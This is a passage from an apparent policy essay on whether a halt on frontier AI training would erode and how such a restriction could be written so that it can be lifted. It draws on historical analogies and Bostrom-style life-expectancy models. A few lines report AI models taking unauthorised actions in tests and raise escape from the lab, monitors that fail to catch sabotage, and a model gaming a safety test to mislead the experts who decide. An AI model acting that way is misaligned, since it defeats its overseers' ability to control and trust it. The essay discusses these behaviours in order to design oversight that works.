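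Most estimates put algorithmic progress in language models ahead of that in computer vision, where the computing needed halved every nine months, but the estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites research finding that the computing needed for a given performance fell by a factor of two to six each year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho's best guess is a factor of ten, with a likely range of 2 to 50. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates a factor of 16 to 60 for developers matching what others have already done. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the cost of running a model at a given benchmark score is also falling, by a factor of five to ten a year.

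Suppose a ban on chip sales raises the cost of training a particular model from $1 billion to $10 billion, and the cost then halves every year. It returns to $1 billion after about 3.3 years (log 10 / log 2). The ban still has an effect then, because without it the same training would cost only $100 million. A tenfold increase in cost therefore delays every developer by about 3.3 years, but it can't prevent them from ever reaching a capability.

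| How fast the cost falls | Time to cancel a tenfold barrier | Time to cancel a thousandfold barrier |
|---|---|---|
| Halves every 2.5 years, as in Barnett's hardware trend | 8.3 years | 25 years |
| Current chip trend alone | 5.8 years | 17 years |
| Halves every year | 3.3 years | 10 years |
| Current chip trend, with algorithms twice as efficient each year | 2.1 years | 6.3 years |
| Current chip trend, with algorithms ten times as efficient each year | 10 months | 2.6 years |

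According to Abiri, training a model to the level of GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 in 2022, so falling costs would have offset a restriction that made training ten times as expensive in 2020 in about two years.

Cheaper chips don't weaken a legal limit on the number of operations in a training run, but better algorithms do, because they let developers train an equally capable model with fewer operations. A dangerous model that needs a hundred times the limit today would fit under it in about four years if algorithms became three times as efficient each year, and in two years if they became ten times as efficient each year. Training would also be harder for inspectors to detect, because fewer chips are easier to hide. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calculates that, at the threefold rate, a model that took 10,000 chips to train in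 2022 would take about 1,000 in 2024. Four years after that, it would take about 14.

### Would the halt slow the trends?

A halt on large training runs would probably slow these trends, both because money and talent would move elsewhere and because much algorithmic progress seems to depend on large runs. Earlier research had estimated that language-model algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with and without the period's main innovations, added estimates from other research, and could explain less than a hundredfold gain at that scale. Most of the rest seems to come from two changes that help large runs much more than small ones: the transformer, which is the design behind current language models, and a better balance between the size of a model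 and the amount of its training data.

If that is right, people confined to small runs would miss much of the progress that is supposed to defeat a ban. They might also make fewer discoveries, since Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that the largest past advances took a lot of computing to develop and validate. But the experiments stopped at about 10^18 operations, and the results were extrapolated to 10^23.

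Ho thinks that better data accounts for much of the progress instead, and small developers could still benefit from that. Distillation, for example, trains a small model on a larger one's output. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities with 3 per cent of the computing. If a halt left today's frontier models in use, developers elsewhere could copy much of what those models can do, though surpassing them would be harder.

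The halt would also come too late for models that companies had already released. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. It also found that in 2025 a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the frontier of 6 to 12 months earlier.

### Encryption and supersonic flight

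Until the end of 1996, the US government classed strong encryption software as a munition. Companies could generally export only products with a key length of up to 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. Netscape therefore offered one web browser to Americans and a weaker one to everybody else. In 1995 a French student broke a message from the weaker version in eight days by using about 120 workstations to try possible keys.

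As people began to shop and bank online, companies needed encryption that their customers could trust. They could buy it abroad, where firms in at least 35 countries made encryption products by 1999. The US government loosened its export controls in stages, and in January 2000 it allowed companies to export most consumer products with keys of any length after a single review. Cheaper computing had helped to end the restriction by making the permitted keys too weak to be worth selling.

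The ban on civil supersonic flight over American land lasted much longer. The Federal Aviation Administration imposed it in 1973 because of sonic booms. In 1964 the government had tested people's tolerance by setting off 1,253 booms over Oklahoma City in six months, and about a quarter of residents said they could not learn to live with them. Congress had stopped paying for Boeing's supersonic airliner in 1971, so no American manufacturer had one to sell. Airlines flew only 14 British-French Concordes, mostly across the Atlantic. In June 2025 Donald Trump ordered the agency to repeal the ban. By then several start-ups were developing supersonic aircraft, and one had flown faster than sound without an audible boom on the ground.

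Commercial value could explain both outcomes, but the cases also differed in other ways. A programmer could send encryption code abroad in seconds, while everyone beneath a supersonic airliner could hear it. Sonic booms annoyed millions of voters, but the harm from strong encryption fell mainly on police and intelligence agencies. The ban on supersonic flight also reduced the commercial value of supersonic aircraft, because few airlines wanted a fast aircraft that had to slow down over land. An observer in 1990 could have concluded that the ban survived because nobody wanted supersonic travel, but the ban was part of the reason nobody invested in it.

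The economic value also has to reach people who can press for a change. European farmers could import genetically modified feed, so the restrictions on growing modified crops cost them little. American software companies had no such alternative. They were losing sales to specific foreign competitors and knew which rule was responsible.

A finished frontier model resembles encryption because it is valuable, easy to copy and available from several countries. A large training run is more like an airliner because it needs expensive equipment that inspectors can find. Governments would therefore have a better chance of enforcing a halt on training than of restricting models that already exist, at least until training becomes much cheaper.

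### The political pressure in 2025 and 2026

Abiri finds that both the United States and China are giving up safety rules to win the AI race, which he calls the "Regulation Sacrifice". In 2025 OpenAI warned the US government that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to overtake America by 2030, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models. In its 2023 rules, China dropped a plan to license all generative AI services in advance but kept its controls on content.

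Abiri thinks the belief is mistaken, partly because leads don't last. On one popular ranking, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 per cent in January 2024 to 1.7 per cent in February 2025. But that gap narrowed while both countries were racing. A country that broke a halt would be racing against competitors that had stopped, and it could keep its lead until they noticed and restarted.

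Companies did not behave as the simple version of the erosion argument predicts. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, and that the heads of the other three leading laboratories, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, supported the call within nine hours. Altman also said that OpenAI would not go public that year because it had too much safety work to do.

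They were asking for a slowdown, not a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hoped for an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, and said the slowdown should last no longer than the American lead over China. Berkowitz noted that nobody in China was changing their mind in the same way. David Sacks dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government.

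Trump rejected the idea two days later. RTL Today's *'I am the hoax buster': Trump rejects AI danger warnings* (2026) reports that he compared fears of AI taking control to warnings about climate change, which he also dismisses. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026) reports that he called efforts to limit the technology part of a "SICK conspiracy". He objected largely because of rivalry with China. "Whoever wins AI, wins," he said, according to Garekar. Later that month he signed a voluntary accord with six companies but did not agree to slow development.

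In this episode, the economic pressure came more through the government than through the laboratories. The companies with the most to gain from speed said they would accept a slower pace if their rivals did too, which suggests that fear of being overtaken drives them at least as much as profit. An enforceable agreement could reduce that fear, but it would do less to satisfy a president who thinks the danger is imaginary and sees world leadership as the prize.

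### Why a halt might hold

AI systems that have not been built yet have no customers to defend them. If a halt left existing models running, people would keep the chatbots they already used and lose only improvements they had never seen. Peter Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, recommends this arrangement partly because it makes a halt politically easier. He works for MIRI and, unlike Matthew Barnett, wants governments to keep the option of restraint. But future AI already has investors, and supersonic airliners had no comparable backing in 1973. Companies have borrowed and built on the assumption that models will keep improving, and their shareholders would notice a halt on the first day.

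A tightly enforced worldwide halt would also leave its opponents without outside examples such as the Californian fares that helped airline reformers or the foreign products that helped American software companies. They could still point to forecasts of AI's benefits, but forecasts are easier to dismiss than cheaper medicine in a neighbouring country. A single successful defector could give them such an example.

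Enforcement might also become stricter as the danger grew. Peter Barnett argues that leaders worried enough to restrain their own developers would probably be worried enough to punish violations abroad, in extreme cases with military force. He notes that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. Governments could move chips into monitored data centres, require chips to report their location, lower the size limit for unmonitored clusters, and restrict research that makes training cheaper.

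This reply has some force, because Matthew Barnett treats enforcement as roughly fixed while the rewards for breaking the rules rise. But officials would have to keep tightening the rules to keep them equally effective. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, inspectors would have to look for clusters a third the size of the previous year's. Regulators could routinely check a few hundred data centres, but checking every room with a dozen chips would require much more surveillance than most voters now accept. A government's willingness to enforce the rules also depends on how dangerous its leaders believe AI is, and an election can change that.

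Peter Barnett rates the forces that could defeat a halt by how easily governments could reverse them. He thinks they could reverse the political influence of AI companies and countries' refusal to accept inspections. He considers the spread of hardware difficult to reverse, and algorithmic progress or the release of a dangerous model almost impossible. If he is right, lobbying is a less serious threat than algorithmic progress, because a government that gives in to lobbying can later change its policy but can't make researchers forget a more efficient way to train a model.

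### A halt that collapses has not been lifted

Unlike reversal, erosion ends a restriction without anyone deciding that it is safe to resume the restricted activity. The US government relaxed its encryption controls because they were hurting American companies without keeping the technology from foreigners. It had not found strong encryption harmless, and the director of the FBI still thought it would protect criminals and terrorists, but the consequences of being wrong about encryption were tolerable.

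If a halt on AI eroded in the same way, the developers most willing to cheat would resume first, in secret. Careful developers would resume later and in a hurry. Safety research that the halt had made possible might help, but nobody would be obliged to use it.

The erosion of restrictions makes a permanent halt less likely, but it also reduces what the wait achieves. In the earlier example, waiting cut the risk of catastrophe from 20 per cent to 10, and was worthwhile if the chance of a permanent halt was below about 11 per cent. If the halt collapses early, when the risk has fallen only to 15 per cent, that limit drops to (0.20 − 0.15) / (1 − 0.15), or about 6 per cent. If the collapse puts reckless developers in the lead and the risk rises above 20 per cent, the wait has made matters worse even though it was temporary.

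## What delay costs in lives and welfare

Lifting a restriction lets companies restart the work, but it doesn't restore the years of life that people lost while they waited. Economists have estimated such losses for nuclear power, genetically modified crops and medicines. Each estimate compares what happened with a guess about what would have happened without the restriction, and most disputes are about that guess.

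### Closed reactors and dirtier air

The most detailed estimate concerns the ten German reactors that closed between 2011 and 2017. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) used a machine-learning model trained on hourly records from German power plants to predict what each plant would have generated if the reactors had stayed open. The closures removed about 53 billion kilowatt-hours of nuclear electricity a year. Hard coal replaced just over half of this, imports about a fifth and gas about a sixth.

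They then worked out how much extra pollution each plant emitted and applied European estimates of its harm to health, which gave more than 1,100 additional deaths a year. At $7.9 million per life, these deaths account for $8.7 billion of the total annual social cost of about $12 billion.

The death toll could easily be wrong by a factor of two. When Jarvis and colleagues instead used readings from pollution monitors near the plants, they got a lower damage estimate of $4.3 billion a year, partly because they counted only people living within 20 kilometres. The published version of the paper (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) puts the total social cost at between €3 billion and €8 billion a year.

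The main objection is that Germany may have built wind and solar power faster because it was phasing out nuclear power. If so, keeping the reactors would have meant fewer wind farms and more coal burned than the model predicts, and the closures did less harm. The economists tested this by assuming that renewable output would have been 30 billion kilowatt-hours lower by 2017 without the phase-out. Deschenes (2022) reports in *Out of phase* that coal and imports still replaced most of the lost nuclear power after the economists allowed for faster investment in renewables.

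Closing reactors also prevents accidents, and Jarvis and colleagues cite an estimate that the Fukushima accident will cost $330–750 billion. If the German closures cost $12 billion a year, they would break even if the ten reactors would otherwise have had a $750 billion accident about once every 60 years, or once in 600 reactor-years. At the bottom of the published range for the closures' annual cost, they would break even at roughly one such accident in 2,000 reactor-years. Nuclear plants worldwide have run for about 20,000 reactor-years and had two accidents on that scale. The closures therefore seem to have cost more than they saved, even on assumptions that favour them. Nobody can do the same calculation for frontier AI, because the accident people fear could kill everyone and there is no record from which to estimate its frequency.

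WePlanet (2026), a campaign group that supports nuclear power, puts the German toll at 24,000 premature deaths. It assumes that fossil fuels, almost entirely coal, replaced the lost electricity. Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen made a similar assumption for the whole world in *Prevented Mortality and Greenhouse Gas Emissions from Historical and Projected Nuclear Power* (2013). They multiplied the nuclear electricity generated between 1971 and 2009 by the number of deaths per unit of fossil-fuel electricity, and concluded that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths.

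Benjamin Sovacool and other critics replied that countries without nuclear power could have saved energy or built renewables. This objection is stronger against forecasts than against the historical figure, because wind and solar power were very expensive for most of the period that figure covers. A larger problem is that Kharecha and Hansen measured the benefit of plants that utilities had built. To estimate the harm from a restriction, one would also have to guess how many more plants utilities would have built without it.

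Higher electricity prices can also cause deaths. Japanese utilities replaced their idle reactors with imported fuel after 2011, and prices rose by as much as 38 per cent in some regions. *Be Cautious with the Precautionary Principle* (Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi, 2019) compares regions and finds that where prices rose more, people used less electricity and more of them died in very cold weather. It estimates that the higher prices caused at least 1,280 extra deaths between 2011 and 2014 in 21 cities with just over a quarter of Japan's population.

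People may also have cut back on electricity because the government asked them to. In *Energy Saving May Kill* (2023), Guojun He and Takanao Tanaka found that official campaigns to save electricity increased deaths on extremely hot days, mainly because people used less air conditioning. The government ran those campaigns because the reactors were idle, so these deaths should also be counted among those attributed to the shutdown.

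### Golden Rice and late medicines

Golden Rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills children in poor countries. Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated in *The economic power of the Golden Rice opposition* (2014) that India had lost about 1.4 million life-years to delay over the previous decade. They also calculated that the delay would have made sense only if India's government believed the rice imposed costs of at least $199 million a year.

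Their estimate assumes that farmers could have planted the rice in the early 2000s. The first version contained little beta-carotene, and researchers announced a much better one only in 2005. In later field trials by the International Rice Research Institute, the rice yielded less than the varieties farmers already grew, so the institute switched to a different line. Indian breeders who had used the abandoned line found that the inserted DNA disrupted one of the plant's own genes and stunted its growth. In *Disembedding grain* (2017), Glenn Stone and Dominic Glover blame the delay more on such problems than on protesters.

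Strict rules on field trials probably made these problems slower to find and fix, so regulation caused some of the agronomic delay. But nobody has separated the regulatory delay from the rest, and the 1.4 million life-years figure is better read as an estimate of what was lost because the rice was unavailable, whatever the reason, than as the harm done by restrictions.

In 2021 the Philippines became the first country to approve Golden Rice for cultivation. In April 2024 its Court of Appeals revoked the permit and ordered a halt until the developers proved that the rice was safe, so the regulator's approval did not end the delay there. India had not approved the rice by then, and the loss of life-years that Wesseler and Zilberman estimated for India has continued to grow.

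In 1962 the US Congress required drug companies to prove that new drugs were effective as well as safe. The economist Sam Peltzman found in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year to about 16. He saw little sign that the drugs that were lost would have been worse than the ones that reached patients. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5–10 per cent tax on prescription drugs.

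The number of new drugs was also falling in countries that had not passed such a law. In 1978, Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Thomas found that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen about sixfold in the United States during the 1960s and about threefold in Britain. Regulation therefore seems to explain part of the American decline, and some probably came from scientists running out of easy discoveries.

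A 1992 law provides a better test, because it made review faster without lowering the formal standard. Companies began paying fees, which the Food and Drug Administration used to hire reviewers and meet deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 life-years from earlier access and lost, at the very most, 56,000 to drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons. But Daniel Carpenter and colleagues found that same year that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to run into safety problems later. An AI regulator could likewise save lives by hiring more examiners, though deadlines might make them careless.

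### How much risk would a longer life justify?

Nobody can name the medicines that a halt on frontier AI would delay, so estimates of the harm from a halt start with the number of people who die now. Bostrom puts this at 170,000 a day. He compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal.

Matthew Barnett's *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* overestimates how many deaths a ten-year delay would cause. It puts the deaths from disease and ageing that AI might have prevented at nearly a billion, but deaths from all causes, at 170,000 a day, come to about 620 million in ten years. AI could not have prevented all of those even if it had arrived on the first day, since new treatments need trials and factories.

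Bostrom's simplest calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average without it. With it, medicine might hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, it lengthens the average life when

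(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, or x < 1 − 40/1,400, which is about 97 per cent.

The threshold depends heavily on the assumption that superintelligence would raise remaining life expectancy to 1,400 years. Bostrom also shows that if it rose only to 60 years, the threshold would fall to 33 per cent. These thresholds are the levels of risk at which a launch stops lengthening the average life. Bostrom does not present them as policy, and they are different from the risk that anyone ought to accept.

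A government would rarely have to choose between allowing frontier AI now and never allowing it. In the timing version, which produced the waiting times given earlier for people with 10, 40 or 60 years left to live, waiting is worthwhile as long as the gain in safety outweighs the ordinary deaths that happen in the meantime.

### An illustration

The starting figures are invented to show how the timing version works. Suppose that people die at a continuous rate of 2.5 per cent a year, which gives them an average of 40 years left. Suppose also that the risk from launching starts at 40 per cent and that safety research reduces it at a continuous rate of 10 per cent a year.

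1. At a risk of 40 per cent, a further year of waiting lowers the risk by about 4 percentage points. It also means that 2.5 per cent of people die before the launch, and they would have had a 60 per cent chance of benefiting. That costs 1.5 points, so waiting is better.
2. The gain and the cost are equal when 0.10 × risk = 0.025 × (1 − risk). This gives a risk of 0.025 / 0.125, or 20 per cent.
3. The risk takes ln 2 / 0.10, or about 6.9 years, to fall from 40 to 20 per cent.
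4. Launching now gives each person 0.60 × 1,400 = 840 expected years.
5. After 6.9 years, 84.1 per cent of people are still alive. They have an 80 per cent chance of a successful launch, worth 0.841 × 0.80 × 1,400, or about 942 years. Adding an average of about 6 years lived during the wait gives 948.
6. Let q be the chance that the pause never ends, which would leave people with their 40 years. Waiting is then worth 948 × (1 − q) + 40q. This is more than 840 only if q is below 108/908, or about 12 per cent.

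Step 2 leaves out the year of ordinary life that a person gains by waiting a year. Including it moves the best date to 7.2 years, when the risk is 19.4 per cent, and the total is still about 948.

If nobody died during the wait and a permanent halt were a total loss, waiting would be worthwhile as long as the chance of a permanent halt was at most 25 per cent. Most of the difference between 25 and 12 per cent comes from the deaths of about 16 per cent of the population before the launch.

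The 12 per cent limit rises quickly if superintelligence brings a smaller benefit. The table keeps the other assumptions and uses the exact formula.

| Remaining years after a successful launch | Best wait | Expected years if launched now | Expected years after the best wait | Chance of a permanent pause that cancels the advantage of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 | 7.2 years | 840 | 948 | 12% |
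| 200 | 9.2 years | 120 | 142 | 21% |
| 100 | 12.0 years | 60 | 76 | 44% |
| 60 | 17.9 years | 36 | 50 | None |

In the last row, launching now gives people fewer years of life than they would have without superintelligence, so waiting is better even if the pause is certain to last forever. A permanent pause is therefore most worrying for someone who expects AI to bring very long lives.

The speed of safety research matters as much as the size of the benefit. If the risk fell by only 1 per cent a year, the break-even risk would be about 70 per cent, and people who faced a risk of 40 per cent would gain by launching at once. On this view, someone who doubts that a pause would make AI much safer therefore has little reason to support one. Barnett has this doubt. He argues that aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them widely and fixed what went wrong, and he expects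 the same of AI. However, most proposals for a halt are meant to prevent an accident that kills everyone, which would leave nobody to fix what went wrong.

### Objections to the model

Small changes in what people are assumed to value can determine whether it is better to launch AI immediately or wait. Suppose that the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 1 per cent a year. In Bostrom's basic version, it is best to launch immediately. If people discount future years at 3 per cent annually, the best wait is 29 years. If life after the launch is also twice as good as life now, immediate launch is best again. If people also value an extra year less when they already expect many, the best wait is a little over four years. Bostrom emphasises that long waits are best only in a limited range of cases, but a government would have to know which case applied.

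Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that hardly anyone would accept such a gamble, because most people care about their descendants and humanity's survival as well as their own lifespan. He thinks developers should have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence, and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent. Bostrom replies in part that these models leave out much of what matters and do not support any particular policy on their own.

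Bostrom's calculation treats a 97 per cent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people. Very few people would accept those certain deaths so that the survivors could live for 1,400 years. Even the gamble would not persuade many people because, as Bostrom notes, few would toss a coin to either double their remaining life or die at once.

Another weakness in Bostrom's argument is that researchers might defeat ageing without superintelligence. He accepts that if people became confident that age-related decline would slow by 90 per cent within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years for superintelligence. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so in his main tables he assumes that nothing else will save today's patients.

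The average also hides the conflict between healthy young people and those too old or ill to wait as long. Bostrom adds that poor people have less to lose from a launch, so giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier date. A majority vote, which Häggström proposes, would probably favour a later date, since most voters are neither very old nor very ill.

In his more elaborate model, Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after developers have built a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system and use it to help with the research. Most of the safety gain would come within about a year. A pause of a few months or years would usually be worthwhile at that point. A halt on training frontier models would come earlier, when each month of delay would lose as many lives but improve safety less.

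The advice to hurry and then pause assumes that developers can safely keep a finished system in the laboratory while they test it. Anthropic's models took unauthorised actions during tests this year. If a more capable system could escape in the same way, the late pause would begin after the most dangerous step, and an early halt would be more valuable than Bostrom's model implies.

### If future generations count

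Someone who counts future generations can use the same formula with one number changed. Ordinary deaths hardly affect the total, because other people will be born, so the main danger of waiting is that something else might destroy humanity first. If the chance of that is 0.1 per cent a year, and this replaces the 2.5 per cent annual death rate for individuals, the break-even risk falls from 20 per cent to 0.001/0.101, or about 1 per cent, and the best wait grows from 7 years to 37.

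Launching now would give humanity a 60 per cent chance of a good future. Waiting 37 years would raise that to about 95 per cent, after allowing for other disasters. If a permanent halt counts as a total loss, waiting is better as long as the chance of such a halt is below about 37 per cent. This limit is much higher than the 12 per cent in the first illustration because the longer wait removes nearly all the risk. It depends on safety research continuing at the same pace throughout the wait.

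Bostrom argued in 2003 that reducing existential risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of over 10 million years. On this view, delay does very little harm, while a permanent halt is a loss comparable to extinction. Supporters should therefore be willing to accept a very long pause but insist on a reliable way to end it. Barnett would not accept even ten years of delay for a one-point reduction in risk, though he would accept one year for a ten-point reduction.

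Barnett partly defends this by denying that AI could end intelligent life. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, he argues that an asteroid would leave the Earth empty, whereas AI systems that destroyed humanity would survive and might settle the galaxy. The disaster would then be the deaths of eight billion people, which he weighs against the billions whom AI might save. This argument holds only if a civilisation of machines would be worth roughly as much as a human one. The machines might have no experiences, or they might care about nothing that people value.

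He also doubts that anyone can predict the effects of a delay over billions of years. This objection is more serious, but it also applies to estimates of the harm from a permanent halt. If we don't try to predict the distant future, we can consider only people alive now and the next few generations. For them, both the deaths during a pause and the risk of extinction are still large.

### The AI that stays in use

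All these illustrations assume that a pause leaves people as they would be without superintelligence. A halt on frontier training would do less harm than in these illustrations, because people could keep using existing models. Researchers could still apply them to drug discovery, and companies could build specialised medical tools if the halt exempted smaller training runs.

If existing AI raised average remaining life from 40 years to 50 during the pause, the yearly death rate would fall from 2.5 to 2 per cent, and the best wait in the first illustration would lengthen from about 7 years to 9. The chance of a permanent pause needed to cancel the advantage of waiting would rise from 12 to about 16 per cent. The change is modest because 50 years is still very short compared with 1,400.

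In a discussion below his essay, Barnett argues that specialised tools would do much less for health than general-purpose systems that can replace human workers. Medical progress also needs new industries to make and deliver treatments. For example, more medical research in 1925 would not have put MRI scanners in hospitals, because the scanners needed large plants for liquefying helium. If he is right, a halt would block the systems with most of the medical value and most of the danger.

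## How to write an AI restriction that can be lifted

The drafters of an AI restriction choose what happens to it if nobody acts, what evidence would end it, who judges that evidence, and who pays for research and inspections while it is in force. Most choices that make the restriction easier to lift also make it easier to lift while frontier AI is still dangerous.

### An end date or an indefinite term

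A sunset clause makes legislators reconsider a rule. In *Temporary Legislation* (2007), the legal scholar Jacob Gersen argued that temporary laws suit newly recognised risks, because legislators can learn more before they decide again. An end date can also help a restriction pass, since some doubters will vote for a trial but not a permanent rule.

In September 1994 the United States banned companies from making many semi-automatic guns, and magazines holding more than ten rounds, for civilians. The ban was set to expire after ten years. In March 2004 the Senate voted 52 to 47 to add a renewal to another gun bill, then rejected that bill by 90 votes to 8. The House never voted on renewal, and the ban lapsed that September, although polls showed that most Americans supported it. The evidence had not settled whether the ban should continue. Christopher Koper, who evaluated it for the Justice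 Department, found that any effect on gun violence was likely to be small, partly because people could keep and resell what they already owned. When supporters tried to restore the ban in 2013, after a massacre at a primary school, only 40 of the 100 senators voted for it.

Surveillance powers have lasted much longer than their sunset clauses first allowed. Sixteen provisions of the Patriot Act, passed after the September 2001 attacks, were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress extended them briefly, then made 14 permanent in 2006 and gave the other two new end dates. It renewed those two repeatedly until March 2020, when they lapsed because the House and Senate failed to agree. In 2012, 2018 and 2024, Congress also renewed a separate power to collect foreigners' communications from American companies.

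The difference is probably who wanted renewal. Intelligence agencies used the surveillance powers and could warn legislators about the next attack. No agency depended on the gun ban in the same way, and its opponents were well organised. But the sunset clauses on surveillance did some good in 2015, two years after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was collecting Americans' phone records in bulk. An approaching deadline helped reformers end that programme in exchange for renewing the other powers.

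An AI restriction with an end date could either lapse or be renewed. It would have rich opponents, as the gun ban did, but a legislator who let it lapse might be blamed for a catastrophe. Drafters could reduce the danger of a sudden lapse by having a lighter rule take effect on the end date, such as a duty to report large training runs and keep inspectors informed.

The main argument for an indefinite term is that nobody knows how long the safety work will take. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a treaty drafted at MIRI under which a halt could last for decades. They accept that five years might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might not be enough. Their treaty would let leaders end the halt sooner if they came to believe a shorter one was acceptable. An indefinite term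 keeps a restriction from lapsing at a bad moment, but the restriction then ends only if its lift condition is met.

### A condition that somebody can test

PauseAI's *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?* recommends stating in advance the condition for lifting a pause, so that the pause does not become a taboo. PauseAI, which campaigns for a global halt, has stated its own condition in two ways, as a "broad consensus" that people know how to develop frontier AI safely and as the point when "building provably safe AI becomes possible". One could be met without the other, since experts might agree that a system was safe enough without any proof, or a proof might fail to persuade the public.

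Scher and colleagues want their treaty to last until the conditions around AI development are "no longer catastrophically dangerous". They suggest more specific tests, including a years-long record of solving alignment problems, agreement that the methods work, and strong controls on misuse. Leaders might also want to deal with unemployment and concentrated power before lifting the halt. Each added condition may be reasonable, but together they could make the halt very hard to end. With five independent conditions, each with a 70 per cent chance of being met within twenty years, the chance of meeting all five by then would be about 17 per cent.

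Some conditions cannot be measured, even though they sound measurable. In *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws*, Bores, Gounardes and colleagues (2026) ask laboratories for pacing that outsiders can verify. But safety and capability have no common unit, so a verifier could not tell when one had "demonstrably surpassed" the other.

A better condition might require a test of a safeguard rather than proof that a model is harmless. Suppose a law let companies resume larger training runs once their monitoring systems could catch at least 99 per cent of sabotage attempts. Independent testers could plant attempts and count how many the monitors missed. If the monitors caught all of about 300 planted attempts, that would support the 99 per cent figure with 95 per cent confidence, by the arithmetic given earlier for safety tests.

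The test would still be imperfect, because a capable model might use methods that the testers had not imagined, and companies might tune their monitors to the planted attempts. The regulator would therefore need the power to change the test. To stop it from changing the requirements partway through, the law could require notice of any change and let companies that had already begun the test finish under the old version.

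### Who must decide, and by when

A condition for lifting a restriction has no effect until somebody with authority finds that it has been met. Setting a review date is not enough. The International Whaling Commission promised to consider new catch limits by 1990, but its moratorium on commercial whaling is still in force. The law has to name the body that decides, require it to rule by a deadline and publish its reasons, and specify what happens if it misses the deadline.

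Members of Congress blocked military base closures for years to protect jobs in their districts. Congress then passed a law in 1990 under which an independent commission drew up a list of closures and the president accepted or rejected it as a whole. If he accepted it, the closures went ahead unless Congress voted down the entire list within 45 days, which it never did. An AI law could work similarly, with a commission's decision to lift a restriction taking effect unless the legislature stopped it. That would prevent a minority from keeping an obsolete rule in place, but it would also speed up a mistaken decision, particularly if AI companies had captured the commission.

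The commission's voting rule matters too. Suppose nine experts vote on whether to lift a restriction, and each independently judges the danger correctly four times out of five.

| Votes needed | Chance of lifting when it is safe | Chance of lifting when it is still dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 9 | 98 per cent | About 1 in 50 |
| 7 of 9 | 74 per cent | About 1 in 3,200 |
| 9 of 9 | 13 per cent | About 1 in 2 million |

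If the danger lasted ten years and the experts voted every year, a simple-majority rule would have an 18 per cent chance of lifting the restriction during that time. Requiring seven votes would reduce the chance to about 0.3 per cent. Once the danger had passed, the seven-vote rule would still have a 93 per cent chance of lifting the restriction within two annual ballots. In this example, a fairly high threshold with frequent ballots therefore works better than a low threshold.

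Real experts would not judge independently, since they would read the same reports. If a model had gamed the main safety test, it might mislead all nine experts. Adding votes gives little protection against a shared mistake, so the commission would also need evidence from several different kinds of test.

### Who bears the burden of proof

When the evidence is inconclusive, a restriction stays in place if developers must prove safety and ends if the government must prove danger. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) argues that a strict duty to prove safety would prohibit transformative AI for the foreseeable future, because every revolutionary technology carries some risk. But if a technology might kill everyone, requiring the government to prove danger first could be fatal.

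In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei puts more of the burden of proof on the government, which would need an outside assessment showing an unacceptable risk before it blocked a model. His proposed law would also guard against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, a response from the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) supports a power to block models but doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgement calls while the science of risk assessment is so weak.

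Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Officials could measure that computing power and raise the cap gradually without deciding whether a particular model was safe. But a company could not earn a higher cap by making its models safer. Amodei prefers to hold back training until safeguards improve, partly because this rewards companies for safety work, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

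The burden of proof could also shift from developers to the government over time. For the first three years, developers might have to show that their safeguards work. After that, the government would have to give evidence of continuing danger to renew the restriction. This would suit a danger that research can clarify, but it would be a poor choice if models were becoming more capable faster than anyone could study them, because the government would take on the burden just as evidence became harder to get.

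### Resuming in stages

Lifting a restriction in stages limits the jump in capabilities from a compute overhang and lets officials stop if something goes wrong. The treaty Scher and colleagues describe already has two levels of restriction. It would prohibit training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for those between 10^22 and 10^24, and its members could change both thresholds.

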